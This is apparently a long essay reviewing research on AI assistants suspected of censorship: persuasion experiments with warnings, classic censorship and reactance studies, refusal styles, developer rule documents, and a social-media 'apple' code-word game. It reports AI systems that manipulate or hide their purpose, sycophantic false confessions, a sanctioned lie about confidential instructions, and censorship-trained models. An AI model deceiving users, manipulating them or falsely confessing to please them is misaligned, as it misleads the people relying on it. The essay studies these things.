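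People may also be able to notice a slant without being able to correct for it. About four-fifths of participants began the opinion task by asking what the subject was. If they had never heard of covenant marriage and the model's answer contained only praise, they could tell it was one-sided, but they didn't know what was missing. In contrast, someone who knows a lot about Apollo can compare the assistant's answer with what they have already read.

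### Comparing the four warnings

The results of the four experiments with warnings look more consistent when converted to the same 100-point scale. One point on DiGiuseppe and Robison's 0–4 scale becomes 25 points.

| Experiment | What people learned about the AI | Points lost | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It learned from the other party's sources, and its maker's head supports that party | 8.5 | 28% |
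| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives, and people can prompt it to persuade | 2 to 3.5 | 48% |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | A campaign told it what to argue and to hide its purpose | 6.8 | about 50% |
| Smith and colleagues | It uses manipulative tactics, marked where they occur | 12.0 | 78% |

The partisan warning removed the smallest share of the AI's effect, but more points than either the general warning about motives or the campaign's disclosed instructions. The share was small because the conversations about economics had such a large effect without a warning, about 30 points. Even after the strongest warning, belief fell by about 21 points, more than in any of the other three experiments without a warning. This comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed, but it suggests that what the AI has to say matters at least as much as what people have heard about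 it. There is much more evidence to help settle whether tax cuts pay for themselves than whether the country needs stronger family ties.

The content of the warnings explains some of the remaining differences. Hearing that ChatGPT learned from slanted text gives people only a vague reason to discount its answers, because a slanted source can still be right about trade deficits. Hearing that a chatbot was instructed to defend a policy gives them a much stronger reason, since the chatbot would have defended that policy however bad it was. A tag on a manipulative phrase is more specific still, because readers can see which words to ignore.

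In three of the experiments, people also had good reason to resist the AI. The campaign's chatbot was hiding its purpose, the AI adviser was trying to harm the people it advised, and the AI in Orchinik and Rand's experiments was instructed to change people's opinions, whatever they were. A warning that makes such an AI less persuasive protects the user. But the partisan warning was about an AI that was instructed to be truthful and was explaining what most economists think, so people who took the warning seriously ended up further from the experts' view.

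### How much the AI gains from seeming neutral

If an assistant loses influence when people think it is biased, some of its influence may come from seeming neutral. People do seem to think AI is more neutral than human opponents. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, in which people read arguments against their own position on issues such as vaccination. Everyone read the same text, but some believed an AI had written it and others believed a person had. Those who believed it came from an AI thought the source was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them. They were also more open to the arguments, more willing to share them and less hostile toward the other side.

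There is weak evidence that people also become more likely to accept an argument, not just more open to it. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that people debating either GPT-4 or another person moved further toward their opponent's view when they thought the opponent was an AI. But some of them may have been persuaded first, and then decided that the opponent was an AI because it had argued so well.

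Conspiracy believers may also trust a chatbot more than a newspaper. Shreya Dubey and other researchers at the University of Amsterdam built a chatbot that offered eight headlines about climate change, four from the scientific mainstream and four from alternative sources. According to PsyPost, people who believe in conspiracy theories tended to trust it. The alternative articles weren't necessarily accurate, so an assistant that copied this design might earn trust by misrepresenting the evidence.

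*Artificial Influence* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found less support for the idea that neutrality matters. Its 1,690 American participants each held a false or unsupported belief and discussed it with ChatGPT for up to five rounds. Some knew it was ChatGPT, while others thought they were talking to an expert or to another survey participant who disagreed with them. Overall, 29% switched to the accurate belief. The supposed expert reduced people's certainty more than the supposed fellow participant did, but ChatGPT under its own name did not. Among people who knew it was ChatGPT, those who considered AI objective and knowledgeable were not persuaded significantly more than those who didn't.

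This seems to contradict DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that attacking ChatGPT's neutrality did reduce its effect. They point out that the earlier study only measured what people already thought about AI. People who consider AI objective may differ from others in many ways, and some of those differences could hide an effect. The opinion that AI isn't very objective is also milder than what participants in the later experiment had just read, with a photograph, about the company whose program they were about to use.

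Both findings can therefore be right. Vague doubts about AI may hardly matter, while a specific reason to distrust the assistant on the subject under discussion reduces its effect. In the COVID-19 experiment in *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, people found a supposed human more neutral than an AI, which suggests that AI's advantage in seeming neutral can also disappear on some subjects.

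People's general trust in AI is a poor guide to how much an AI will influence them. Orchinik and Rand's warning halved the AI's influence without significantly lowering participants' trust in AI. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found the opposite in two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A message discrediting AI-generated information in advance made people trust such information less, but it didn't significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article. So an assistant can't predict from a user's low opinion of AI how that user will respond to a particular argument.

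Doubts about an assistant's competence can also affect how people respond to it. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, showed people a false claim about gun ownership and crime, followed by a correction from an automated fact-checker. When the researchers described the fact-checker as 67% accurate, people still believed the claim more if it suited their existing views. This tendency was weaker when the researchers described it as 97% accurate. The fact-checker didn't discuss its verdict, so people had little besides its stated accuracy to judge it by.

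### No experiment on censorship itself

None of these experiments told people that an assistant was forbidden to tell the truth about a subject. The partisan warnings described knowledge bias, and even the strongest one said only that ChatGPT might unintentionally reflect the other party's outlook. No published experiment appears to have led randomly chosen participants to believe that an assistant was censored and then measured how they responded to its evidence.

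Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, came fairly close to telling people the assistant was biased. They had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either American and named DiscoveryAI or Chinese and named ZhengheAI. Both were GPT-4o. Before the debate, people were less likely to trust the Chinese chatbot the way they would trust a person, but they expected it to work just as well. After the debate, they had moved about as far toward the Chinese chatbot's position as toward the American one's.

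This is encouraging for an assistant that users distrust because of who made it, but the title's claim that persuasive power "does not depend" on perceived origin is too strong. DiGiuseppe and Robison calculated they needed about 500 people in each group to reliably detect a 25% drop in the effect, but Liu and colleagues had about 200 for each nationality. Participants also read nothing about state control. Even those who assumed a Chinese chatbot was censored had little reason to expect censorship on subjects that don't concern the Chinese government.

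The British experiment is closer in another respect, because its participants read the orders that the chatbot was following. They knew it really was under someone else's control, and about half of its effect remained. They could still judge its reasons for a policy on their merits. But the orders told the chatbot to use facts and evidence, whereas someone who believes that an assistant lies under orders would doubt its facts too.

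A suspicion people have held for years may also be harder to overcome than one prompted by a warning they read on a screen a minute earlier. The warnings in these experiments came from researchers, whereas users often hear such accusations from people they trust. DiGiuseppe and Robison call for tests of attacks from openly partisan sources and for tests in repeated everyday use.

Testing the effect of suspected censorship without deceiving participants would be difficult, because researchers can't truthfully say that an ordinary assistant isn't allowed to discuss the moon landings. They could restrict a model themselves and tell participants so, or describe a Chinese model's real omissions about Tiananmen and then have it discuss Apollo. Some participants would get only a denial, others would get reasons, and others would get a question to look up themselves. The researchers would then measure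 belief in both the disputed claim and the censorship claim. If people respond to a distrusted source as the probability calculations predict, suspicion should remove most of the effect of the denial and much less of the effect of what participants looked up.

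## Experiments on refusals and suppressed information

In the experiments with warnings, the assistant always answered. When an assistant refuses, a suspicious user has no answer to evaluate and may take the refusal as proof of censorship. In the early 1970s, psychologists began testing how people react to withheld messages, using speeches that human censors had supposedly banned.

### Moving toward a speech nobody heard

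Some inoculation messages try to provoke reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966 as the motivation to regain a freedom that someone has removed or threatened. *Cultural Differences in Psychological Reactance* (Ng, Kermani and Lalonde, 2015) explains that reactance can make people think better of whatever is forbidden, become more likely to do it and feel angry at whoever forbade it. Someone who can't hear a censored speech can still assert their freedom by adopting the opinion it would have defended.

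In 1971, Ashmore, Ramchandra and Jones told students that the dean had censored a speech they were going to hear, and told them what position it took. These students agreed with the position more than students who only gave their opinion, whether or not they had agreed with it to begin with. In *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975) describe one possible explanation, that the students disliked the dean and moved away from what they took to be the dean's view.

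Worchel and Arnold tested that explanation in 1973 by telling students that a speech had been censored, either by a group they liked or by one they disliked. Students moved toward the censored position in both cases. When the experimenter overrode the ban and said he would play the speech anyway, students moved toward the position if they disliked the censor and away from it if they liked the censor. If this applies to assistants, a user who can easily find the information elsewhere may be influenced less by reactance than by their opinion of the company behind the refusal.

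The 1975 experiment, with 194 students at the University of North Carolina, also varied the censor's expertise. Most students disagreed with one speech, which argued that police should never be allowed on campus, and agreed with the other, which argued that mixed dormitories were good for university life. The experimenter said he couldn't play the speech because a group had objected. The group was either the campus YM-YWCA, a Christian organisation that students liked, or the John Birch Society, a right-wing group that they disliked. Some students also heard that the group had just finished a two-year study of the subject. A second experimenter then asked for their opinions in a seemingly unrelated survey. The average ratings for the speech about police were as follows.

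| What students heard about the speech | Average rating (1 = agree, 21 = disagree) |
|---|---|
| No mention of censorship | 16.4 |
| Banned by a disliked group | 11.5 |
| Banned by a disliked group that had studied the subject | 11.0 |
| Banned by a liked group | 12.4 |
| Banned by a liked group that had studied the subject | 17.5 |

In three of the four censored conditions, students moved from clear disagreement to roughly the middle of the scale without hearing any arguments, and they wanted to hear the speech more. In the fourth, where a liked and knowledgeable group banned the speech, they wanted to hear it less and kept their opinion. With the speech about dormitories, students agreed more strongly regardless of who had banned it.

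Some of this could be sensible inference, since a speech that a group you dislike wants to silence may contain something you would approve of. But students also moved toward the speech about police when a group they liked had banned it, and toward the speech about dormitories when that group had studied the subject. Reactance explains those results better. Students who kept their opinion about the police thought no better of the YM-YWCA's reason for the ban than other students did, so Worchel and colleagues doubt that a censor can win people over by justifying the ban.

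The two explanations make different predictions about an assistant that refuses a whole category of questions, whatever the answers. In the probability example, such a refusal barely changes the user's belief in the disputed claim. Reactance could still push the user toward the claim, because the assistant has refused to answer.

But these students were judging how a university should be run. It is easier to become more favorable to an opinion about dormitories than to become convinced that NASA faked a moon landing. The researchers also measured the change only once, in the same session.

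The YM-YWCA, which students liked, also lost some goodwill after it censored a speech, except where its expertise had persuaded them. The John Birch Society's low rating didn't change, and Worchel and colleagues suggest that people may have expected censorship from it. A refusal may therefore do more harm to an assistant's standing with a user who trusts it than with one who already calls it censored.

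Censoring part of a message can also backfire. In another experiment, a minority argued persuasively against the majority view, and a censor removed some of its message. Removing a third made no significant difference, but removing two-thirds made the minority more influential. It was most influential when it was also prevented from arguing further. A filter that visibly cuts off an assistant's answer halfway, as DeepSeek's app has done, might have a similar effect.

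### Who reacts most strongly

People's history with censorship affects how they respond to it. Ng and colleagues had 294 Canadian students read a passage in favour of censoring social media, supposedly written by either a first-year student or the Canadian government. Students of Iranian background reacted more strongly when the passage came from the government, scoring 4.95 on a seven-point scale of reactance, compared with 4.32 when it came from a student. Students of European or East Asian background reacted about equally to both.

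Around 55% of the Iranian Canadians said that they or someone they knew had experienced censorship of social media, or that they had read a book or watched a film knowing it was censored, compared with 36% and 23% in the other two groups. This experience statistically accounted for part of the difference in reactance. The reactance scale combined items about irritation with statements such as "I think people should have the right to information", so it partly measured political conviction. Still, an assistant that treats every angry reply to a refusal as conspiracy thinking will probably misjudge people who have lived under censorship.

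Forceful wording can provoke reactance too. Bessarabova (2010) found that messages that strongly threatened people's freedom moved their attitudes and intentions in the opposite direction to the one intended. A refusal that also tells users what they should think could plausibly have the same effect, though her messages didn't involve censorship.

### News that people think the state has deleted

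Wong and Liang's experiment comes closer to a disputed claim because it concerns news. In an online survey in China, they found that people considered a news item more credible when they believed the state had censored it. Awareness of censorship also made people less willing to turn to the government for help.

By Bayes' rule, readers should find a deleted report more believable if they think the government deletes true reports more often than false ones. But causation could also run the other way, since people who already found a report credible may have been more likely to think the state wanted it removed. A Chinese reader also has much better grounds for treating suppression as evidence of truth than someone whose chatbot refuses to discuss the moon.

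### Blocked websites in China

Hobbs and Roberts (2018) studied a case of censorship outside the laboratory. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. Many of its users then downloaded a virtual private network (VPN), software that gets around the block by routing a connection through a computer abroad. One VPN rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China to the sixth.

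About 53% of the Instagram users in the sample kept using it from mainland China after the block. A VPN also let them reach sites that China had blocked for years. The number of new Twitter accounts in the sample rose more than sixfold on the day of the block. Most of the newcomers first followed entertainers and athletes, but within days they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, although those counts cover readers outside China too.

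Instagram lost almost half its users, and those who stayed mostly wanted to keep a habit, rather than wanting something because it was forbidden. They came across political information because the tool that let them use Instagram again also unblocked everything else. Hobbs and Roberts call this a *gateway effect*. In *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) report that a crisis can also lead more people to evade censorship.

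Something similar could happen with assistants. A user whose assistant starts deleting love scenes may switch to one with fewer restrictions and later ask it about vaccines. If the new assistant is also less accurate, the first one's filter will have affected the user's beliefs about vaccines, a subject it didn't restrict.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether people look for censored information once they can reach it. They gave some of 1,800 university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool for bypassing censorship. According to their 2018 draft, nearly half never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

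Some students with the tool also received small rewards for visiting Western news sites over four months. They kept reading these sites after the rewards stopped, trusted them more and became more sceptical of the Chinese government. About 23% of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. Relatively little of what they learned spread to others. If a student regularly read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly.

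The students in Beijing knew to some extent that their news was censored, but this alone didn't make them want to read what was missing. This seems to contradict the American experiments. The difference may be because the American students had just lost a speech they had come to hear, while most of the Beijing students had never regularly read foreign news. People may also come to see long-standing censorship as a normal part of the internet. The Apollo user is more like the American students, having just asked a question and expected a reply.

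Chen and Yang's results also suggest that access to good evidence may do little unless people have a reason to look at it. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." If an assistant refuses without doing that, the user has to choose where to look next, and the Apollo user may well choose the podcaster.

### Partial answers and flat refusals

Early research compared different ways AI assistants refuse requests. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that people considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than denials that gave information or suggested something else.

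In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three styles of refusal from that study and added *partial compliance*, in which the assistant gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on. Each of the 480 participants judged eight replies. The requests sounded harmless, but the researchers gave participants an innocent motive for some and a harmful one for others. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes was either a humorist compiling a book or someone looking for material to offend people.

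Participants preferred full answers, even when their assigned motive was harmful. Every kind of refusal lowered their ratings of the assistant's helpfulness, their satisfaction and their willingness to use it again. But partial compliance lowered them less than half as much as a flat refusal such as "I can't answer that." Explaining the refusal or redirecting the participant to a safer topic fell in between. The participant's motive affected these ratings much less than how well the reply matched their expectations.

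This may be less useful advice for an assistant than it looks, because the partial answers in the experiment were not fully candid. The researchers defined them as "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and the replies included no notice that anything was missing. Qiu and colleagues warn that DeepSeek's silent omissions can likewise lead users to think an answer is complete.

A user who already suspects censorship has more reason to look for what is missing. If they find a gap that the assistant concealed, they have better evidence of censorship than an open refusal would have provided. An assistant could avoid this by saying what kind of detail it is leaving out and why. Zheng and colleagues didn't test that version, and it may be less popular than the partial compliance they did test, which people may have liked partly because they didn't notice they had been refused.

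Current training may also discourage partial answers. Developers often use *reward models*, programs that score replies during training, and Zheng and colleagues found that several of them gave partial compliance their lowest scores. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 recent models. Only 4% of the replies complied partially, while 17% complied fully.

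Most of the models usually justified their refusals on ethical grounds, saying the request was harmful or wrong. Li and colleagues note that this puts the blame on the user, whereas citing the developer's rules puts it on the company. Either reason can backfire with a suspicious user. An ethical objection to a question about Apollo treats curiosity as misconduct, and "my guidelines don't allow me to discuss this" nearly repeats the user's claim. If such a rule exists, though, citing it is the honest explanation. Li and colleagues studied how models word their refusals but didn't test how users react to each reason.

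### Rare and frequent refusals

A user's reaction may also depend on how often the assistant has refused before. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans a series of 18 questions with an AI's replies. The AI refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the participant's group. Half of the remaining replies were correct and half were false. For some refusals, the AI explained either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information conflicted.

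When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When refusals were frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. An explanation made occasional refusals less annoying, but users were still dissatisfied with them, since even 1.91 is very low.

Participants preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such preferences may teach it to guess when it should admit that it doesn't know. Guessing would be especially harmful with the Apollo user, who could later catch a mistake and take it for a lie.

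Participants rated the answers of an AI that sometimes refused as neither more nor less accurate than those of one that never did. Refusing didn't make its answers more believable, as it might have if participants had seen refusals as a sign that the AI was careful. Participants' overall opinion of the two AIs was also about the same. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the AI lower overall if it refused.

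So an occasional refusal needn't damage trust in an assistant's other answers, at least on ordinary questions. But the researchers left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion, and none of the refusals mentioned a rule or prohibition. An AI that says it found conflicting information gives little reason to suspect a cover-up. Participants also saw refusals mixed with answers on many subjects, whereas a user who asks only about Apollo might see only refusals.

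### From annoyance to belief

Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues measured people's reactions to the replies, such as satisfaction and frustration, and Nahar and colleagues also measured how accurate the answers seemed. Neither group asked people what they believed about a subject before and after a refusal, so the experiments don't show whether a refusal strengthens belief in the disputed claim. Someone can be annoyed by a refusal without becoming more convinced of anything, or can accept it politely and conclude that the assistant is hiding something.

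The older experiments did measure opinions and show that suppression can change them, but the students knew which position the censor had suppressed. When an assistant declines to discuss the moon landings, it doesn't say what its answer would have been, so users have to guess. Someone with no firm view may suppose that the company wants to avoid an argument. The Apollo user already has a theory about what the assistant would say if it were free to speak, and a refusal doesn't contradict it.

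## What an assistant can say to a user who calls it censored

An assistant that keeps talking to the Apollo user still needs an honest reply to "You have to say that. You're not allowed to say anything else." It can't simply call the accusation false, because its developer has written rules about what it may say. Some developers publish these rules, so users can check the accusation against them.

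### What developers tell their assistants

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document of rules and sample replies, tells the company's models never to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. It counts omitting viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics as steering. In one example, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square, and the document marks both a refusal and a history of the square that leaves out 1989 as violations. On factual questions, an assistant should follow the best evidence. It may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it shouldn't try to persuade the user.

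These rules are from October 2025. OpenAI has since revised them, for example by adding the principles for teenagers announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, is a long essay addressed mainly to the model. Askell and Carlsmith write in it that Claude should "basically never directly lie", even to be kind. Claude should hold beliefs only as firmly as the evidence allows, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. It may decline a request without giving reasons, but it must be open about declining. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document in training, partly to rank possible replies.

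xAI's rules for Grok were much shorter. In prompts that it published in 2025, the company told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream authority and media, and not to mention its instructions unless a user explicitly asked about them. A suspicious user might find such an assistant refreshingly independent. But if its maker ordered the scepticism, the user has no more reason to trust it than an ordered defence of NASA.

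The companies differ most over hidden instructions. OpenAI treats the wording of these instructions as private by default and tells its models not to confirm or deny that confidential ones exist. In one example, a hidden instruction marked strictly confidential bans the word "delve". If the user asks whether the instructions include that word, the assistant should decline to answer. If the user keeps pressing and asks whether the assistant has recently seen the phrase "Never use the word", the approved answer is "NO", which OpenAI itself calls a lie. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare and forbids lying to protect instructions not marked confidential.

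Askell and Carlsmith allow a business that builds a product on Claude to give it another name and tell it not to discuss certain subjects. They don't allow the business to have it deny being Claude or give users false information that could deceive them. By contrast, OpenAI's rule against lying is a default that a business can override with an explicit instruction, although the company warns that misleading people this way may break its usage policies.

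OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the assistant's objectivity. The Apollo user's accusation contradicts that promise if they are using ChatGPT, but not necessarily if they are using another company's product built on the same model.

Neither promise settles the matter, because the user has to take the company's word for it. Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the rules. And if the assistant picked up a habit in training, there is no instruction to disclose.

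### Six replies to the Apollo user

An assistant could answer the accusation in at least six ways. In the last column of the table, "direct" means researchers have tested something very close to the reply with an AI, and "by analogy" means the evidence comes from a different situation.

| Reply | What it claims | Can the assistant know this? | Evidence on its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not censored." | Nothing restricts its answers | No | By analogy, little effect |
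| "I can't discuss that." | Only that it won't answer | Yes | By analogy, may add to the appeal of the hidden answer |
| "You're right, they won't let me say it." | The censorship claim is true | Only if it can read such an instruction | Untested |
| "I have rules, and I can't inspect my training." | It has limits, some of them unknown | Yes | By analogy, may raise trust |
| "Here is something you can check without me." | A fact about Apollo | Often | Direct for the disputed claim, untested for the censorship claim |
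| "Who would you trust to settle this?" | Nothing | It makes no claim | Untested, though probability theory supports it |

A flat denial that the assistant is censored is uninformative and, as a general statement, false. Any user can show this within a minute by asking a mainstream assistant for help with a bomb, which it will refuse. A narrower statement about its instructions is safer. The assistant can read those for the current conversation, so it may be able to say, for example, that they don't mention the moon landings.

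OpenAI's confidentiality rule can get in the way of even that. The company wants the assistant to decline the question about "delve" whether or not the word is there, so that the refusal reveals nothing. This is a sensible way to keep a secret, but a user who asks "Have they told you what to say about Apollo?" and hears "Sorry, I can't help with that" will probably take it as a yes, even if the instructions only concern the length of the replies. The company does allow its assistants to share some facts about their instructions, and this seems a good time to do so.

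Refusing to discuss the Apollo landings is even harder to justify. OpenAI's rules forbid avoiding a topic only because it is controversial, and facts about the landings endanger nobody.

An assistant that agrees with the user when it can't see any such instruction is making up a confession, even though agreeing may keep the conversation friendly. It also gives the user false evidence about Apollo. In the earlier worked example, proof that the assistant was muzzled raised the user's belief in the hoax from 70% to 81%. The assistant can still agree with the parts of what the user says that are true, such as that companies shape their products' answers and that users can't see most of how they do it.

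Offering checkable evidence is the best-supported approach, because facts made Costello and colleagues' AI dialogues much more effective. But this user has just dismissed the explanation of the flag, so a longer version is unlikely to help. The assistant needs evidence that the user can get from another source. Letting the user decide what to look up would also help answer the charge of cherry-picking.

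That last reply depends on the order of its steps. The user first names a source that would have wanted to expose a fake, then says what they would expect to find there if the landings were real and if they weren't, and only then looks. Committing to a prediction first makes the result harder to explain away. The reply can still fail, because the user may name the podcaster as the source they trust. The assistant should then say openly that someone who sells hoax videos is a poor judge of whether the landings were real. Many users also won't look anything up, like many of the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment.

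An assistant can combine the last three replies. For example, it can admit its limits in two sentences and then give the user a question to check.

### What admitting a weakness costs

Nobody appears to have tested whether an assistant gains by admitting to restrictions, but researchers have long studied *two-sided messages*, which mention points against the speaker's own position. In *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999), Daniel O'Keefe combined more than a hundred comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages. Two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones if they refuted the opposing points (a correlation of about 0.08) and slightly less persuasive if they only mentioned them (about −0.05). In advertising, mentioning a drawback without refuting it made the message more credible but no more persuasive.

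If this applies here, an assistant that says only "I do have restrictions" may become slightly less convincing. It should also explain why the restrictions it knows of don't affect what it says about Apollo. Likewise, an assistant that admits how little the rod in the flag proves should also say what evidence would be better.

Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes for *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. They compared vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with messages that were open about its good or bad features. Openness about the bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine, but it also raised their trust in the health authorities and lowered their belief in conspiracy theories. The vague messages didn't increase acceptance,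 and they left people more suspicious.

A drawback is a reason to think less of a vaccine, so the fall in acceptance when people learn of one isn't a failure of communication. But an assistant's admission that it won't write erotica is a fact about the assistant and gives no reason to think the moon landings were fake. A vague admission can still do harm, because a user who reads "there are things I'm not allowed to say" may assume that the truth about Apollo is one of them, so the assistant should name the kinds of things it refuses.

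The people in these experiments were judging health authorities, and most had not accused them of lying under orders. A user who accuses an assistant of this may treat any admission as a *limited hangout*, a small confession that distracts from a larger secret. The main reason to admit limits is therefore honesty, though doing so may also increase trust.

### When the user is right

Sometimes the assistant is wrong about the disputed claim, as ChatGPT was about the killing of Charlie Kirk. If a user insists that a cover-up came to light last month, an assistant that can search the web should do so before disagreeing. An assistant without search should say when its training text ends and that it can't rule out something more recent.

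When an assistant changes its answer, it should say why. "I've now read two reports from the inquiry, and you were right" gives the user something to check, while "You make a fair point" might mean only that the assistant gave in after the user complained three times. OpenAI asks for the factual part of an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. A good test of a concession is therefore whether the assistant would also have changed its answer for a more polite user. If not, it shouldn't change it for this one.

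In other cases the user is right about the restriction. In one *Model Spec* example, a user asks why the assistant won't help write erotica. In the approved reply, the assistant says that it follows company policies that currently prohibit such content, finds and quotes what the company has published about possibly relaxing them, and offers help with plot and characters. The company rejects a reply that argues the ban is good and another in which the assistant lets the user talk it out of the rule. Admitting a rule without defending it suits a suspicious user, who may well accept that the rule exists but will resent a lecture on why it is right.

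A business's private instructions make this harder. OpenAI says that an assistant mustn't quietly follow them in a way that misleads the user, unless the business has explicitly marked them as confidential. For instance, an assistant told to use only metric units should tell a user who asks for miles that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. By the same reasoning, a museum's chatbot that may discuss only the museum could tell the Apollo user that it can't discuss the moon landings and suggest a general assistant or a library. This is still a refusal, but the chatbot isn't singling out Apollo, because it has to refuse every subject except the museum.

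Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to help with a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. This silent partial compliance was the most popular form of refusal in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, so users may approve less of an assistant that avoids it. Askell and Carlsmith do let Claude keep its reasons to itself, but when a user suspects censorship, it would do better to give them whenever it can.

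None of this advice helps with a model like Qwen3, because its censorship training may also have shaped its answers about its own restrictions. A user who asks such a model about Chinese politics needs another source, and another assistant can tell them that.

### "Say 'apple' if they're forcing you"

Some users try to get a message past the suspected censor. In a game from social media videos, the user tells an assistant to answer in one word, and to say "apple" whenever it is being forced to say no but wants to say yes. The user then asks whether the government is hiding something. The assistant says "apple", and the user takes this as a secret yes from an assistant that isn't allowed to speak freely.

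A language model that says "apple" when a user asks it to do so as a sign that it is censored has followed the user's instructions. The user set up a story in which someone is censoring the assistant, and "apple" continues that story. An uncensored model can do this as easily as a censored one. Suppose a censored assistant would say "apple" 80% of the time and an uncensored one 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.07, and a user who was 78% sure that the assistant was censored should now be 79% sure.

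Models also tend to tell people what they seem to want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues challenged assistants' answers by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. The researchers traced part of the problem to training on human ratings, because raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Those models are long out of date, but the results show that an assistant's confession can be weak evidence that what it confesses is true.

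Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know aren't the speaker's real view. An assistant that plays a gagged robot for a user's short story isn't lying. But a user who asks the assistant to say "apple" if it is being censored sincerely believes the answer will reveal the truth. Saying "apple" to that user works as a sincere assertion, and a false one if the assistant knows of no such pressure. Askell and Carlsmith also tell Claude that it needn't go along with people who insist that its "true self" differs from how it presents itself. That is sound advice for the code-word game, though an assistant could misuse it to dismiss a serious question about its training.

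An assistant that just declines to play the game, in which "apple" is supposed to signal censorship, will look guilty. It can instead offer a control, where the user plays the same game about a claim they know is false, such as that their own town doesn't exist. If the assistant says "apple" again, the word was never a signal of censorship. The user can run this test on any assistant, including one they trust.

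The idea behind the game has some basis, since Qwen3 models do sometimes give true answers that training has suppressed. But Casademunt and colleagues could recognise those answers because they already knew from other sources what had happened. A user who has only the assistant's word can't tell whether an answer is a suppressed truth or was made up to satisfy the request.

### When the suspicion may be part of a delusion

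Believing that a company has censored its chatbot isn't a sign of illness, and for some companies and subjects the belief is correct. But it may be a sign of illness if the user thinks that the assistant is sending them personal messages, or that the people who control it are following them. An assistant can't diagnose the user, and debating the evidence of censorship may not address the user's problem.

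OpenAI has a rule for this case that neither businesses nor users can switch off. The assistant should acknowledge what the user feels without affirming or adding to an ungrounded belief. In one example, a user who shows no distress says that newscasters on television can read their thoughts. In the approved reply, the assistant acknowledges that the connection seems strong to the user, mentions coincidence, and asks whether the newscasters sometimes said things unrelated to the user's thoughts. In a second version, the user finds the experience stressful and wants help working out why the newscasters are targeting them. OpenAI considers the same gentle question inadequate here. The assistant should instead say that it can't tell them why they would be singled out, that stress can bring on such experiences, and that a clinician or someone they trust could help.

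An assistant shouldn't play the apple game with a user who thinks its answers about Apollo contain signals meant for them, since one "apple" could confirm the whole belief. It also shouldn't apologize for being unable to speak freely. It can say plainly that it isn't sending hidden messages, then ask how the user is sleeping and whether somebody is with them.

An assistant that answers an ordinary complaint about censorship by suggesting a therapist insults the user and confirms that it is avoiding the subject. Distress, lack of sleep and the belief that a plot targets the user personally are better signs of trouble than the belief that a plot exists.

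The experiments on AI dialogues are little guide here, because their participants were survey volunteers and not people in a crisis.

### Whether to persuade or only inform

After an assistant has given its evidence, it must decide whether to keep trying to persuade the user. One view is that it should, because false beliefs about vaccines can hurt the believer's children, AI dialogues reduce such beliefs, and holding back when it could help is also a choice.

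OpenAI considers forming one's own opinions a core part of human autonomy, and by default it wants the assistant to support the user's exploration without trying to influence the conclusion. A user can ask for persuasion instead. If somebody writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the assistant should argue, and OpenAI considers it a violation if the assistant replies that it isn't there to convince anyone.

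Askell and Carlsmith leave more room for argument. Claude may say that something is false and use evidence and sound reasoning to change a person's mind. But they want it to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could make a whole society think alike. They also treat it as a sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling the user how it is trying to influence them, or expects that the user would be upset to find out.

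The AI in Costello and colleagues' experiments had hidden instructions to persuade people, so it would do badly on this test. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people such instructions, the chatbot's effect halved. A suspicious user is already looking for instructions like these, and is right about an assistant that has them.

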